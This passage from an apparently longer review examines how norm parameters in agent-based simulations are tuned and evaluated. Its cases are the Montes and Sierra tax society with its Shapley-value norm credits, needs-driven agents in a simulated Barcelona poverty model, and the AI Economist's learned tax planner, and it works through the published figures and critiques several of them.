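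The agents therefore vote on the settings of the rules, not on how well a solution serves their values. An agent that picks its share of the fund at least votes for more money, but one that picks the tax rate votes for the solution that taxes its own group most. Evaders can vote for heavier fines on evaders. All votes on detection favour a higher rate, which may partly explain why the winning solutions have such high rates. Because the favourites are random, the result is not evidence of what any group wants.

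The solution that won with five values taxes the poorest group at 71 per cent, the highest rate of the five groups, although that group's stated value is a low tax rate. That group's score is 0.29, although the searches had found solutions that scored 1. The richest group wants as large a share of wealth as possible and gets 24 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent it would have under perfect equality. The fourth group scores 1.05, which would require it to receive the whole fund and pay nothing, but the solution taxes it at 44 per cent and gives it about a fifth of the payouts. The score and the settings cannot both be right.

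In a vote on values, each agent would rank the solutions by their scores on its own value. For real people, the designer would also need to know what they value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) starts from such data. It describes each person by how well they think each policy option serves each value and how much weight they give to each value. Each person also has a limit on how far they will move from their own position. In repeated rounds, people shift towards others within reach and cut the link to anyone too far away, until each remaining group agrees on a position.

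They applied this to 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The widest limits put everyone in one group. Limits set at the median distance between participants produced eight groups, and tighter ones produced 45, many with a single member. The eight groups disagreed sharply, with one ranking becoming the Netherlands' supplier of sustainable energy first among six options and another ranking it last.

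Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people end up closer to their own views in several groups than under one consensus. This follows partly from the method, because smaller groups of similar people need less compromise. The limits on compromise also came from the spread of the data, not from asking participants how far they would go. Still, the method reveals disagreement that a single set of weights would hide. Each group might get its own rules where rules can vary by district, but a national tax code cannot vary this way, so somebody still has to choose between the groups.

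How to make that choice is an open research problem. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, call for multi-objective optimisation that weighs short-term efficiency against the fit between norms and values. They propose selecting among the candidate norms with tools from computational social choice, the study of voting and other methods of collective decision. They want a procedure that is fair, hard to manipulate and transparent to the people it affects. They also expect the chosen norms to become outdated, because members come and go and people's priorities change, sometimes in response to the norms themselves.

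## Finding which rule does the work

A search returns twelve numbers and a score, but it doesn't show which norms produced the score. A government needs that information to decide whether to drop a rule or whether its inspections are worth paying for. Montes and Sierra work this out using the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. "Value" here means a payoff, not a moral value, so "credit" is clearer.

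### Averaging over orders

Switching off one norm at a time and measuring how far the score falls is a misleading test of each norm's contribution when norms depend on each other. If a fine does nothing without detection, and detection does little without a fine, then removing either one loses most of the pair's benefit, and adding the two losses counts the same benefit twice.

The Shapley value instead switches the norms on one at a time, records how much the alignment changes as each joins, and repeats this for every possible order. A norm's credit is its average contribution:

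credit of norm i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [ Algn(earlier norms plus i) − Algn(earlier norms) ]

Here n is the number of norms and n! is the number of orders, which is 24 for the four norms of the tax society.

Switching a norm off needs a definition, because a tax code always has some tax rate, even if the rate is zero. Montes and Sierra replace the norm's parameters with those of a baseline system, which must leave the society in its initial state on every path. Their baseline sets the tax rates, the detection probability and the fine to 0. The shares of the fund can't all be 0 because they must add up to 1, so each group gets a fifth.

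The society of five compliant agents with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 shows the calculation for two norms, collection and redistribution. These are the equality scores after one step, using the rates and shares that the search found for equality:

| Norms switched on | Equality score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.360 |
| Redistribution only | 0.360 |
| Collection only | 0.560 |
| Both | 0.584 |

If collection comes first, it adds 0.200 and redistribution then adds 0.024. If redistribution comes first, it adds nothing, because the fund is empty, and collection then adds 0.224. Averaged over the two orders, collection adds 0.212 and redistribution adds 0.012.

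### The published credits

Montes and Sierra calculated credits for the three settings they had tuned for equality, for fairness and for the product of the two:

| | Equality | Fairness | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the credits | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
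| Gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The credits should add up to the gain over the baseline. In any one order, the score moves from the baseline to the full system in four steps, so the four contributions sum to the gain. Averaging over orders preserves this total. The gain is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61 for equality and 0.93 − (−0.59) = 1.52 for fairness.

The 0.34 is the equality score of the starting fortunes, which the baseline never changes. Each fortune is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. For a uniform distribution between two limits, Munoz, Pavia and Alvarez, in *Gini index for the Uniform distribution with user-defined lower and upper limits*, give the index as

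G = (max − min) / (3 × (max + min)) = 100 / 300 = 1/3

The equality score is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 0.333. A sample of 200 agents has a slightly lower Gini index on average, because the formula for a sample also counts each agent's zero difference from itself. This raises the score to about 0.336, which rounds to 0.34.

For the combined value, the printed credits add up to 0.83. Montes and Sierra give the sum as 0.88 in their appendix, which matches the gain, and Montes repeats that figure in the thesis. Rounding four credits to two decimals can shift the sum by at most 0.02, so at least one printed number must be wrong. The equality and fairness columns don't have this problem. The 2021 paper by Montes and Sierra has 0.08 for detection under equality and 0.41 for fines under fairness, but these differences are too small to matter.

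### Why collection gets the credit for equality

Montes and Sierra conclude from the first column that the wealth distribution shrinks as soon as the authority collects the taxes. In the 2021 version, they add that paying out the fund in roughly equal parts only shifts everyone's wealth upwards, so the Gini index must fall mostly before the payout.

That can't be right, because the Gini index measures gaps relative to average wealth. A tax that takes the same fraction from everyone shrinks the gaps and the average in proportion, and leaves the index exactly where it was. An equal payout leaves the gaps alone but raises the average, so the index falls. The rates found for equality are fairly flat, and the five-agent example behaves as this suggests:

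| Stage | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.320 |
| After the tax, before any payout | 0.315 |
| After an equal payout | 0.220 |
| After the payout with the tuned shares instead | 0.208 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from paying the collected money back out. It is counted under collection because the baseline already includes equal payouts, which start automatically once there is money in the fund. The 0.03 for redistribution measures only the benefit of replacing equal shares with the tuned ones, not the benefit of payouts themselves. Stopping payouts would remove most of the equality.

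The same caution applies to fairness. Redistribution's value of 0.45 there measures the benefit of replacing equal shares with the tuned ones, which cut the poorest group's share of the fund from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

### Zero credit does not mean idle

Collection earns 0.00 for the combined value, which Montes and Sierra call surprising. It would be easy to infer that the tax rates could be dropped. But if every rate is zero, there is no tax to evade and nothing in the fund. No money moves, and the combined score falls from 0.66 to the baseline's −0.22. (This assumes that the fine is a fraction of the evaded tax, the reading that the published scores favour.)

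Collection's zero is an average of gains and losses. In a quarter of the orders, collection is added last and contributes the full 0.88, so its contribution in the other three quarters must average about −0.29. The contribution can be negative because taxation without effective enforcement makes evaders rich. Fairness, which is −0.59 at the baseline, then falls further while equality may still rise, so their product gets worse.

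A norm is idle, or "null", if adding it never changes the alignment, whichever other norms are already on. Every idle norm has zero credit, but the reverse holds only in a monotone system, where adding a norm never lowers the alignment. In such a system, a norm's contributions are all zero or positive, so if their average is zero, each of them must be zero.

Montes and Sierra tested whether the system is monotone by checking every case. Four norms can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and there are 32 ways to add one norm to a combination that lacks it. The system is monotone if alignment doesn't fall in any of the 32, which was true only in the equality setting.

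The credits confirm that the other two fail. Collection adds 1.52 to fairness when it joins last, which by itself contributes 0.38 to the average. Its credit, which is that average, is only 0.19, so collection must lower fairness in some of the other orders.

However, random error can easily make the test fail. The eight combinations without collection all have the same true alignment, and 12 of the 32 comparisons are between them. If each combination were estimated from its own random runs, the estimates would differ slightly by chance and pass all 12 comparisons only about once in 840 attempts. The equality setting passed, so the program presumably reused the same starting fortunes or allowed a margin. Anyone repeating the test should do one or the other.

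Even in a monotone system, a norm with a small credit can have a sizeable effect in some orders. Montes and Sierra describe every norm except collection as having little or no effect on equality. Detection's credit there is 0.07, but in half of the orders detection joins before collection, when there is no tax to evade, so it adds nothing. In the other half it must add 0.14 on average, nearly a quarter of the total gain. Fines can matter only after both collection and detection have joined, which happens in a third of the orders. Their average effect in those orders is three times their credit, or about 0.03 for equality and 1.26 for fairness.

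Montes and Sierra advise against starting from the baseline and tuning one norm at a time. This search might be quicker, but it relies on the best system being monotone, which nobody can know in advance. The tax society shows another difficulty. If the designer tuned the probability of detection first, every value would be equally good, because the baseline has no taxes.

### The choice of baseline

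More than one baseline meets the requirement of leaving the society unchanged. When every tax rate is zero, the fund is empty, so its shares can take any values. A baseline that gives the whole fund to the richest group meets the requirement as well as one with equal shares.

In the five-agent example, switching on collection with that baseline sends all the tax money to the richest agent, and the equality score falls from 0.360 to 0.079. Adding the tuned shares then raises it to 0.584. The credits change completely:

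| | Baseline with equal shares | Baseline with everything to the richest |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.212 | −0.028 |
| Redistribution | 0.012 | 0.252 |
| Sum | 0.224 | 0.224 |

The rules, the agents, the metric and the total gain are the same in both columns. Equal shares are a more natural starting point, but that is a judgement about which comparison is interesting and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

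Researchers who use the Shapley value to divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs face the same problem, because they have to choose a reference value to stand in for an absent input. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results are highly sensitive to this choice and that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference. Setting everything to zero doesn't solve the problem, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In the tax society, zero has a clear meaning for a tax rate, but the shares of the fund have no zero setting.

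This weakens the usual argument for the Shapley value, which is that no other division satisfies four reasonable conditions: the credits add up to the total, idle members get nothing, members with identical effects get equal credit, and the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate credits. Montes and Sierra prove versions of the first three for norms and set the fourth aside, since it would help only if the combined value were a weighted sum. But the division is unique only once someone has fixed the score of every combination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that those scores can be set up in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness becomes meaningless.

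*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the milder view that different baselines answer different questions, and that the mistake is to leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. Montes and Sierra state their baseline. They also considered one with an alignment of exactly zero, which would make the credits add up to the alignment itself, but rejected it because it might not exist and would be hard to interpret. Their mistake was to read the credit for replacing equal shares as the credit for redistribution.

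### Cost, grouping and behaviour

Every additional norm doubles the number of combinations. Four norms need 16 alignments, or 8,000 paths at 500 each, which is far less computation than the search takes. Twenty norms would need about a million alignments and 524 million paths, or six days at a thousand paths per second. A designer can estimate the credits from a random sample of orders, but can't prove from a sample that a system is monotone, because an untested combination might violate monotonicity.

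Credit also goes to whole norms, so the 0.50 for collection covers five tax rates and doesn't show which of them matter. The designer could treat each rate as a separate norm, which would make eight norms and 256 combinations, but this would also change the other norms' credits, because credit depends partly on how the designer divides the rules into norms. Suppose a gain appears only when taxation, detection and fines are all on. Each gets a third of the credit. If the designer had written detection and fines as a single enforcement norm, taxation would get half, even though the society would behave identically.

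The 16 alignments behind the credits would be more useful than the credits themselves to a government considering a repeal. They would show the effect of removing only detection, without averaging that case with societies that have no taxes.

The alignments and the credits both depend on how the agents behave. Evaders in the tax society evade regardless of the penalty, so a fine can get credit only for the money it takes from those who are caught. In a society where people weigh the risk, a fine might work mainly by deterring evasion, and the more people it deterred, the fewer fines would be collected. The 0.01 credited to fines for equality does not include this deterrent effect.

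## Agents with fixed habits or needs

In the tax society, 190 agents pay at every step and ten try to evade at every step, whatever the tax rate or fine. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple. They expect the best normative system to depend on how agents reason and on how many there are of each kind. They did not test this, but part of the answer can be worked out by hand.

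### What a calculating agent would do

Consider an agent that knows the rules, cares only about its wealth at the end of the current step, and is risk-neutral, which means that it values a gamble at its average payoff. If the fine is a fraction of the evaded tax, evading costs this agent on average

catch × (1 + fine)

times the tax it owes. Whenever this number is below 1, evading is cheaper than paying.

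| Setting | Detection | Fine | Average cost of evading, as a share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 44% | 61% | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 45% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highest product | 31% | 77% | 0.55 |
| Highest compatibility | 45% | 85% | 0.83 |

Under all four settings, every such agent would evade. For heavily taxed groups, the true cost of evading is even lower than the table's figures, because the authority can't take more than an agent has. Under the fairness setting, a caught evader in the fourth group would owe 112 per cent of its wealth but can pay only 100, so evading costs it 0.45 ÷ 0.72 = 0.63 of the tax.

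The calculation leaves out the part of an agent's own tax that returns to it through the fund, which with 200 agents is never much more than 1 per cent of what it pays. It also leaves out later steps. A far-sighted agent under the fairness setting might not want to climb from the third group to the fourth, where the tax is higher and the payout smaller.

The rule can also be read as setting the fine as a fraction of wealth, which changes the result. Under the equality setting, an evader in the richest group then loses on average 0.44 × (0.27 + 0.61) = 39 per cent of its wealth, compared with 27 per cent if it pays. Evading also loses more than paying in the other four groups, so nobody would evade. Only the top two groups would evade under the fairness setting, everyone except the poorest group under the product setting, and groups 2, 3 and 5 under the highest-compatibility setting. The published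 fairness scores better fit the first reading, in which everyone evades.

### What happens to the scores

If all 200 agents evade, 40 of them are always in the poorest fifth, so the fairness score is

2 × (40 ÷ 200) − 1 = −0.6

in every run and under every normative system. A search for fairness would have nothing to go on, because all the candidates would tie.

Montes and Sierra note that the metric needs changing if there are more than 40 evaders, since they can't all fit in the poorest group and the top score would fall below +1. The obvious change, counting what share of the 40 poorest agents are evaders, would always give a score of +1 if everyone evades. The metric also can't give a good score to a tax authority that deters all evasion, because with no evaders it divides zero by zero.

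The equality score still varies, but it falls a long way. As an approximation, suppose that all groups pay the average rate of the equality setting, 27.4 per cent, and receive equal payouts. At each step, 56 per cent of the agents escape detection and keep everything, and the rest lose about 44 per cent of their wealth. Write k for the fraction an agent keeps. After several steps, the spread of wealth settles at

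(standard deviation ÷ average)² = Var(k) ÷ (1 − E[k²]) ≈ 0.048 ÷ 0.302 ≈ 0.16

so the standard deviation is about 40 per cent of the average. For a bell-shaped distribution, this means a Gini index of about 0.22 and an equality score of about 0.55. The published score is 0.95. The remaining inequality comes from luck, since some agents have just been caught and others have escaped for several steps.

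The confiscatory code, which takes everything from everyone and pays it back equally, does even worse. It scores above 0.9 when 190 agents always pay. But if everyone evades and the authority catches half of them at each step, half of the agents hold one payout, a quarter hold two, an eighth hold three, and so on. The Gini index of that distribution is 1/3, so the equality score is also about 1/3, roughly the same as in the society with no rules.

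A search over calculating agents would probably recommend different numbers. Detection and fines cost nothing in the model, so the search would likely raise both to their limits, a 50 per cent chance of detection and a 100 per cent fine. At those limits, evading costs as much as paying on average, so even a slight reluctance to cheat would make agents pay. This works only for tax rates up to 50 per cent, because a caught evader must be able to pay double the tax. At the fairness setting's rates of 72 and 66 per cent, the top two groups would still be better off evading.

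### Why people might pay anyway

Economists have a standard model of this choice, which Allingham and Sandmo (1972) introduced in *Income Tax Evasion*. A taxpayer with income W decides how much of it, X, to declare. The tax rate is θ, and with probability p an audit finds the hidden income and charges a penalty rate π on it. The taxpayer chooses X to maximise

(1 − p) × U(W − θX) + p × U(W − θX − π(W − X))

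where U, the utility function, measures how much the taxpayer values a given amount of money. For a risk-averse taxpayer, each extra euro is worth a little less than the last, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps.

Taxpayers gain by hiding a small amount of income if pπ is less than θ, however much they dislike risk, because the risk in a very small gamble is negligible. Risk aversion therefore limits how much people hide but does not make them fully honest. Yitzhaki (1974) changed the penalty to a multiple of the evaded tax. The condition for hiding some income then becomes p × (1 + fine) < 1, as in the table above, and no longer depends on the tax rate.

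Agents in the tax society evade completely or not at all, so strong risk aversion could make them pay. In the worked example, the richest of the five agents starts with 90 under the equality setting. If it pays, it ends the step with 75.6. If it evades, it ends with 99.9 if it escapes and 60.8 if the authority catches it, for an average of 82.7. The gamble's value to the agent depends on its relative risk aversion, which economic models often set between 1 and 3. At 1, the gamble is worth as much to the agent as a certain 80.3, and at 2, a certain 77.9. At 3, it is worth 75.5, just less than paying. So only quite cautious agents would pay for this reason alone.

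Honesty is another reason. Suppose cheating feels as bad to an agent as losing some fraction of the tax. A risk-neutral agent pays if that fraction is at least 0.29 under the equality setting, 0.30 under the fairness setting, 0.45 under the product setting and 0.17 under the highest-compatibility setting. The product setting therefore relies most on people's honesty, which the search that found it did not take into account.

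People also pay because they have no opportunity to cheat. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues analysed a large audit experiment in Denmark and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks report directly to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. In the tax society, all wealth is equally easy to hide, so a designer can't test a rule that requires banks to report.

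Finally, people may care about their reputation or copy those around them. Agent-based models of tax evasion often mix several motives. Hokamp and Pickhardt (2010), in *Income Tax Evasion in a Society of Heterogeneous Agents*, combined taxpayers who calculate with ones who imitate others, declare everything on principle or make random errors. A small increase in the fine could have a large effect if it leads enough calculating agents to pay and the imitators follow. The share of each type then matters as much as the norm parameters, and the designer has to estimate it from evidence about the population rather than choose it.

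### Agents driven by needs

A behaviour model can also start from what agents need, rather than from a fixed habit or a calculation about money. Curto, Montes, Sierra and colleagues planned to extend norm tuning in this direction to address poverty. Their paper, *A Norm Optimisation Approach to SDGs*, proposed writing poverty policies as parametric norms and tuning them with a genetic algorithm. They wanted to include aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's term for the rejection of poor people. Their preliminary idea was that each agent would accept only a certain range of parameter values, which would affect its willingness to obey. Compliance would then have depended on the parameter values, which it does not in the tax society.

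The model that Montes, Curto and colleagues (2022) went on to design in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* does not have this link, because they judged psychological research on bias against the poor too limited to support it. They placed the discrimination in the laws instead, and assumed that all agents know the rules and that the authorities apply them perfectly.

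They adapted the agents' decision-making from a model that Frank Dignum and colleagues had built to study Covid-19 policies. That model is based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, implemented the design for Barcelona and left out self-fulfilment because they were interested in basic needs.

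Each need has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1, which decays by a fixed percentage at every step. Its urgency is 1 minus that level. A table lists how much satisfaction the agent expects each action to bring for each need, again from 0 to 1. Going to the grocery store fully satisfies the need for food, for example, and going out for leisure satisfies it partly. The agent gives every available action the score

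score(action) = Σ over categories [ importance × Σ over needs (expected satisfaction × urgency) ]

and takes the action with the highest score. The level of each need then rises by half of the expected satisfaction.

Suppose an agent's food level is 0.2 and its friendship level is 0.5, so the urgencies are 0.8 and 0.5. Physical needs have an importance of 1, and belonging has an importance of 0.6. Going to the store brings 1 for food and 0.1 for friendship, while going out brings 0.3 for food and 1 for friendship.

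| | Store | Going out |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83 | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.54 |
| Second choice, with food now at 0.7 and friendship at 0.55 | 1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.33 | 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.36 |

The agent buys food first and then goes out. (The second row leaves out decay.) If the importance of belonging were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the second scores would be 0.32 and 0.27, and the agent would go to the store twice.

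An agent's status (employed, unemployed, retired or homeless) determines which actions are available, how fast its needs decay and how much satisfaction it expects. An agent also needs enough money to buy food. Agents choose freely only from 5 pm. Before that, employed agents have to work, and at night everyone has to sleep.

Aguilera and colleagues set the weights, decay rates and expected satisfactions by hand, running trials for each status and adjusting the numbers until the agents' actions, needs and trend in wealth looked typical. Small adjustments can have large effects. A need that keeps 98 per cent of its level each hour falls from 1 to 0.62 in a day, while one that keeps 95 per cent falls to 0.29. Because the researchers tuned the agents partly on wealth, whose distribution the simulation is supposed to predict, a plausible-looking result is weak evidence that the agents' behaviour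 is right.

These agents make choices but, like the evaders in the tax society, they can't be deterred. The formula has no term for a penalty, so an agent doesn't consider a fine before it steals food. The fine affects behaviour only afterwards, when the agent has less money to spend. The simulation can therefore show how a punishment harms people, but not whether it would deter them.

Recent simulations still use needs-driven agents. *SF-LIFE* (2026) generates daily movements around San Francisco from agents' needs for food, company and errands. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) still uses equations for hunger and fatigue, but uses a language model to assess needs such as safety and belonging.

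### Six rules in a simulated Barcelona

Aguilera and colleagues selected six rules that Spanish or local authorities enforce or have debated. They labelled three of the rules discriminatory against the poor, with help from organisations that work on poverty and homelessness. They tested all 64 combinations of the rules being on or off, running each ten times. Each run simulated 100 agents over four months in a city that represents four districts of Barcelona.

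| | Rule | Effect on the Gini index when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 1. Unemployed agents receive 700 euros a month | Falls |
| Supportive | 2. Agents with no money receive a minimum income of 735 euros a month | Rises by about 3.5% |
| Supportive | 3. Homeless agents receive a home after a month | Rises by about 3.5% |
| Punitive | 4. Agents who sleep on the street or steal food pay a fine of 500 euros | Rises by about 3.5% |
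| Punitive | 5. Agents who do the same but can't pay go to prison | Rises by 18.3% |
| Punitive | 6. Agents with no money lose their home after a month | Rises by 4.7% |

Together, the three supportive rules lower the Gini index by 18.8 per cent, and the three punitive rules raise it by 20.8 per cent. Of all 64 combinations, using the supportive rules alone gives the lowest index, 0.405, and using every rule except the unemployment benefit gives the highest, 0.600. On Montes and Sierra's equality metric, these two combinations would score 0.19 and −0.20. A society with none of the rules has an index of about 0.50 and would score about 0.

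Most of the improvement seems to come from the unemployment benefit. Without any rules, 24 per cent of agents end up with next to nothing. The benefit alone reduces this to 7.9 per cent, and all three supportive rules together to 7.0 per cent. The 64 combinations are what a designer would need to calculate each rule's Shapley credit, but Aguilera and colleagues compare the combinations directly.

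The minimum income has a puzzling result. It pays slightly more per month than the unemployment benefit and goes to agents with no money, yet the share of agents with next to nothing rises from 24 to 27 per cent. Aguilera and colleagues explain that the payment affects everyone equally and so barely changes the distribution. This doesn't fit their own list of rules, which limits the payment to agents with no money. (The passage also swaps the numbers of the minimum income and the housing rule.)

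The increase in inequality may not be real. The Gini index varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the standard error is about 0.006 for an average over ten runs and about 0.009 for the difference between two such averages. A rise of 3.5 per cent is about 0.017, or roughly two standard errors. With six rules to test, one or two differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The effects of the prison rule and the two bundles are far too large to be due to chance.

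A bigger problem is the number of homeless agents. In the runs without rules, 28 per cent of the agents with next to nothing are homeless, which is 6.7 per cent of all agents. In Barcelona itself, 1,063 people slept on the street in 2022, according to *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025). That is less than 0.1 per cent of about 1.6 million residents. The count leaves out people in shelters, but the gap is still very large. A simulation with 100 agents could hardly avoid this gap, since a realistic share would round to zero. But the gap means that rules aimed at homeless people, such as the fine and the prison rule, influence the simulated Gini index much more than they could influence Barcelona's.

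Aguilera and colleagues present the results as evidence that discrimination against the poor is associated with greater inequality. But the simulation doesn't use the labels, and no agent treats another worse for being poor. The supportive rules mostly give money or homes to people who lack them, and the punitive rules mostly take these away. None of the six rules raises money for the benefits, so nobody in the society pays for them. Under these conditions, almost any behaviour model would show the same overall pattern. The detailed results, such as the ranking of individual rules, depend more on the hand-set numbers.

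This study compares norms but does not tune them. The benefit stays at 700 euros and the fine at 500, so the results don't show whether 600 or 900 would be better. Curto and colleagues had planned to tune the norms by treating those amounts as parameters and searching over them. The behaviour model would need work before that. Aguilera wrote in 2025 that the Barcelona model needs technical and conceptual refinement before it can inform real decisions.

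### Values from surveys

One proposed refinement is to take the agents' motives from data. Simulations often use a synthetic population, a set of artificial people whose ages, incomes and other attributes follow the statistics of a real place. *Value-Enriched Population Synthesis* (Aguilera, Albertí and colleagues, 2024) adds values, political views, opinions and priorities in life, for about 70 attributes per person.

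No single source for Barcelona contains all of this. Census records cover 120,000 people but contain nothing about values, and the city's values survey covers only about 1,300. Aguilera and colleagues join five sources with a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which attributes depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each attribute. They start from core attributes that every source records, such as age and gender, and link the other attributes to these. Suppose 20 per cent of residents in the census are in a certain age group, and 30 per cent of that group in the values survey call work very important. The program puts each synthetic person in that age group with a probability of 20 per cent, and gives anyone in the group that view of work with a probability of 30 per cent.

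This preserves links within each source but can lose links between sources. For example, the number of friends comes from one survey and materialism from another, so if people with few friends were more materialist at every age and level of education, the synthetic population would not show it. The sources also date from different years, between 2011 and 2023. Aguilera and colleagues left validating the population and using it in a simulation to future work.

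Survey data could replace some of the arbitrary choices in both models. The importance that people give to family or work could inform the weights in the needs formula. Instead of ten evaders, the tax society could have a share based on the European Values Study, which asks whether cheating on tax can ever be justified. But survey answers do not specify how people would behave in a given situation. Someone who rates family at 9 out of 10 may or may not skip a meal to visit a relative, and people who condemn tax evasion may still evade when the fine is low. Surveys of general attitudes also do not measure how behaviour changes with the size of a fine, which the designer needs to know to tune it.

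Later work by the same group moves away from the needs formula. Aguilera, Curto and Osman (2025), in *Barriers to Healthcare*, argue that ranking needs as Maslow did, or simply maximising resources, misses the real constraints poor people face. They simulated two equally sick homeless people in Barcelona, where only registered residents can use primary healthcare. The agents learn by trial and error what restores their health. The registered agent recovers after two visits to a doctor. The unregistered agent needs seven actions, because it has to deal with social services before it can register. Their healthcare costs 210 euros in total, compared with 120 euros if both could see a doctor immediately. In this test a social worker is always nearby, so the registration rule is the only obstacle.

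## Agents that learn or reason in language

In the tax society, agents behave the same way under every tax code, so a program can score each one as soon as it has run the simulation. If agents change their behaviour when the rates change, the program has to let them adjust before it scores the result.

### Scoring a rule after agents adapt

The search then has two levels. A planner, which can be a person or a program, sets the norm parameters, and each agent looks for the behaviour that serves it best under them. The planner's problem is

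N* = argmax score(N, the behaviour that agents settle on under N)

Choosing norm parameters is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the planner) moves first and followers (the agents) respond. To judge a single candidate set of parameters, the planner first has to work out how the agents would respond to it.

The simplest tax model shows how far this can move the answer. Suppose a government taxes all income at one rate τ and wants as much revenue as possible. Total income is

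z = z₀ × (1 − τ)^e

where z₀ is income without any tax and 1 − τ is the fraction that people keep. The exponent e, called the elasticity of income, measures how strongly income responds. If e is 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in the fraction people keep lowers income by about 0.5 per cent. Revenue is τ × z, so a higher rate takes more of each euro but leaves fewer euros to tax. The two effects balance when 1 − τ = eτ, which gives

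τ* = 1 / (1 + e)

| Elasticity e | Rate that raises most revenue | Income left, as a share of income without tax | Revenue, as a share of income without tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The tax society belongs in the top row, since its agents don't respond to tax rates.

A government that guesses e wrongly can lose a lot of revenue. If it believes e is 0.25, it will set a tax rate of 80 per cent. If e is really 1, income will fall to a fifth of what it would be without tax, and the government will raise 16 per cent of that untaxed income instead of the 25 per cent it could have raised with a lower rate.

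The objective matters too. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the tax rates that maximise social welfare. For a flat tax, as Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) show in an appendix to *LLM Economist*, it comes down to

τ* = (1 − g) / (1 − g + e)

The parameter g is the value of leaving money with people in proportion to their income, relative to sharing the same money equally. A government that cares only about revenue has g = 0. When e is 0.5, raising g from 0 to 0.5 lowers the best rate from 67 to 50 per cent. Keeping g at 0 and raising e from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by the same amount. A recommended rate of 50 per cent could therefore reflect either a judgement about values or an assumption about behaviour.

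Past data may not give the right elasticity, e, for a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people's behaviour was partly a response to the old policy. An elasticity measured when a tax rose from 30 to 35 per cent may not hold at 70 per cent. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a reason to simulate agents that work out a new response to each new rule.

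### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt. Four agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A house earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each agent's utility rises with its coins, by a little less for each extra coin, and falls with its labour.

The agents learn their strategies by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. Without taxes, they learned to specialise. The least skilled gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled, who built houses.

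The planner, another neural network, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner can observe what the agents own but not how skilled they are. Its reward is equality (based on the Gini index) multiplied by productivity (the total number of coins).

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, the 2018 US federal schedule and the Saez formula. The product of equality and productivity was 16 per cent higher under the planner than under the Saez formula. Equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower under the planner than with no taxes.

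Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) revised the work under the same main title, and a journal published it in 2022. In the new version, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12 per cent with four agents and by 8.6 per cent with ten. When they scored outcomes by the agents' average utility, weighted towards those with low incomes, the lead was 8 per cent with four agents and 2 per cent with ten.

The lead is probably smaller partly because the competing formula was better tuned. The formula needs a value for the elasticity, e, which the 2020 version estimated by regression on the agents' incomes and tax rates. For the 2021 version, the researchers tried many values and kept the one that worked best. In the four-agent world, regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula did best with about 3. In the simple revenue model above, those values give tax rates of 53 and 25 per cent.

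Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to interactions between agents. When the tax rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins rises, the most skilled agent buys fewer materials. Prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes are far below that bracket. The Saez formula assumes that agents don't affect one another in this way.

### Training both levels at once

Learning at two levels is unstable because the planner and the agents each keep changing the problem the other must solve. If the planner starts learning too early, it learns from how untrained agents react to a tax rather than how well-adapted ones would. High random taxes early in training can also make all work unprofitable, so the agents may learn to do nothing.

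Zheng and colleagues therefore train the agents without taxes first and gradually introduce the disutility of labour. Once taxes begin, the highest permitted rate rises slowly from 10 to 100 per cent. The planner initially sets rates almost at random, so that the agents learn to respond to many different rates before it starts to optimise. In the 2021 version, the stage with taxes took a billion steps.

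The researchers checked the method in a much simpler economy where the right answer is known. A hundred agents each choose once how much to work, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's income. The planner's tax rates closely matched those of the Saez formula.

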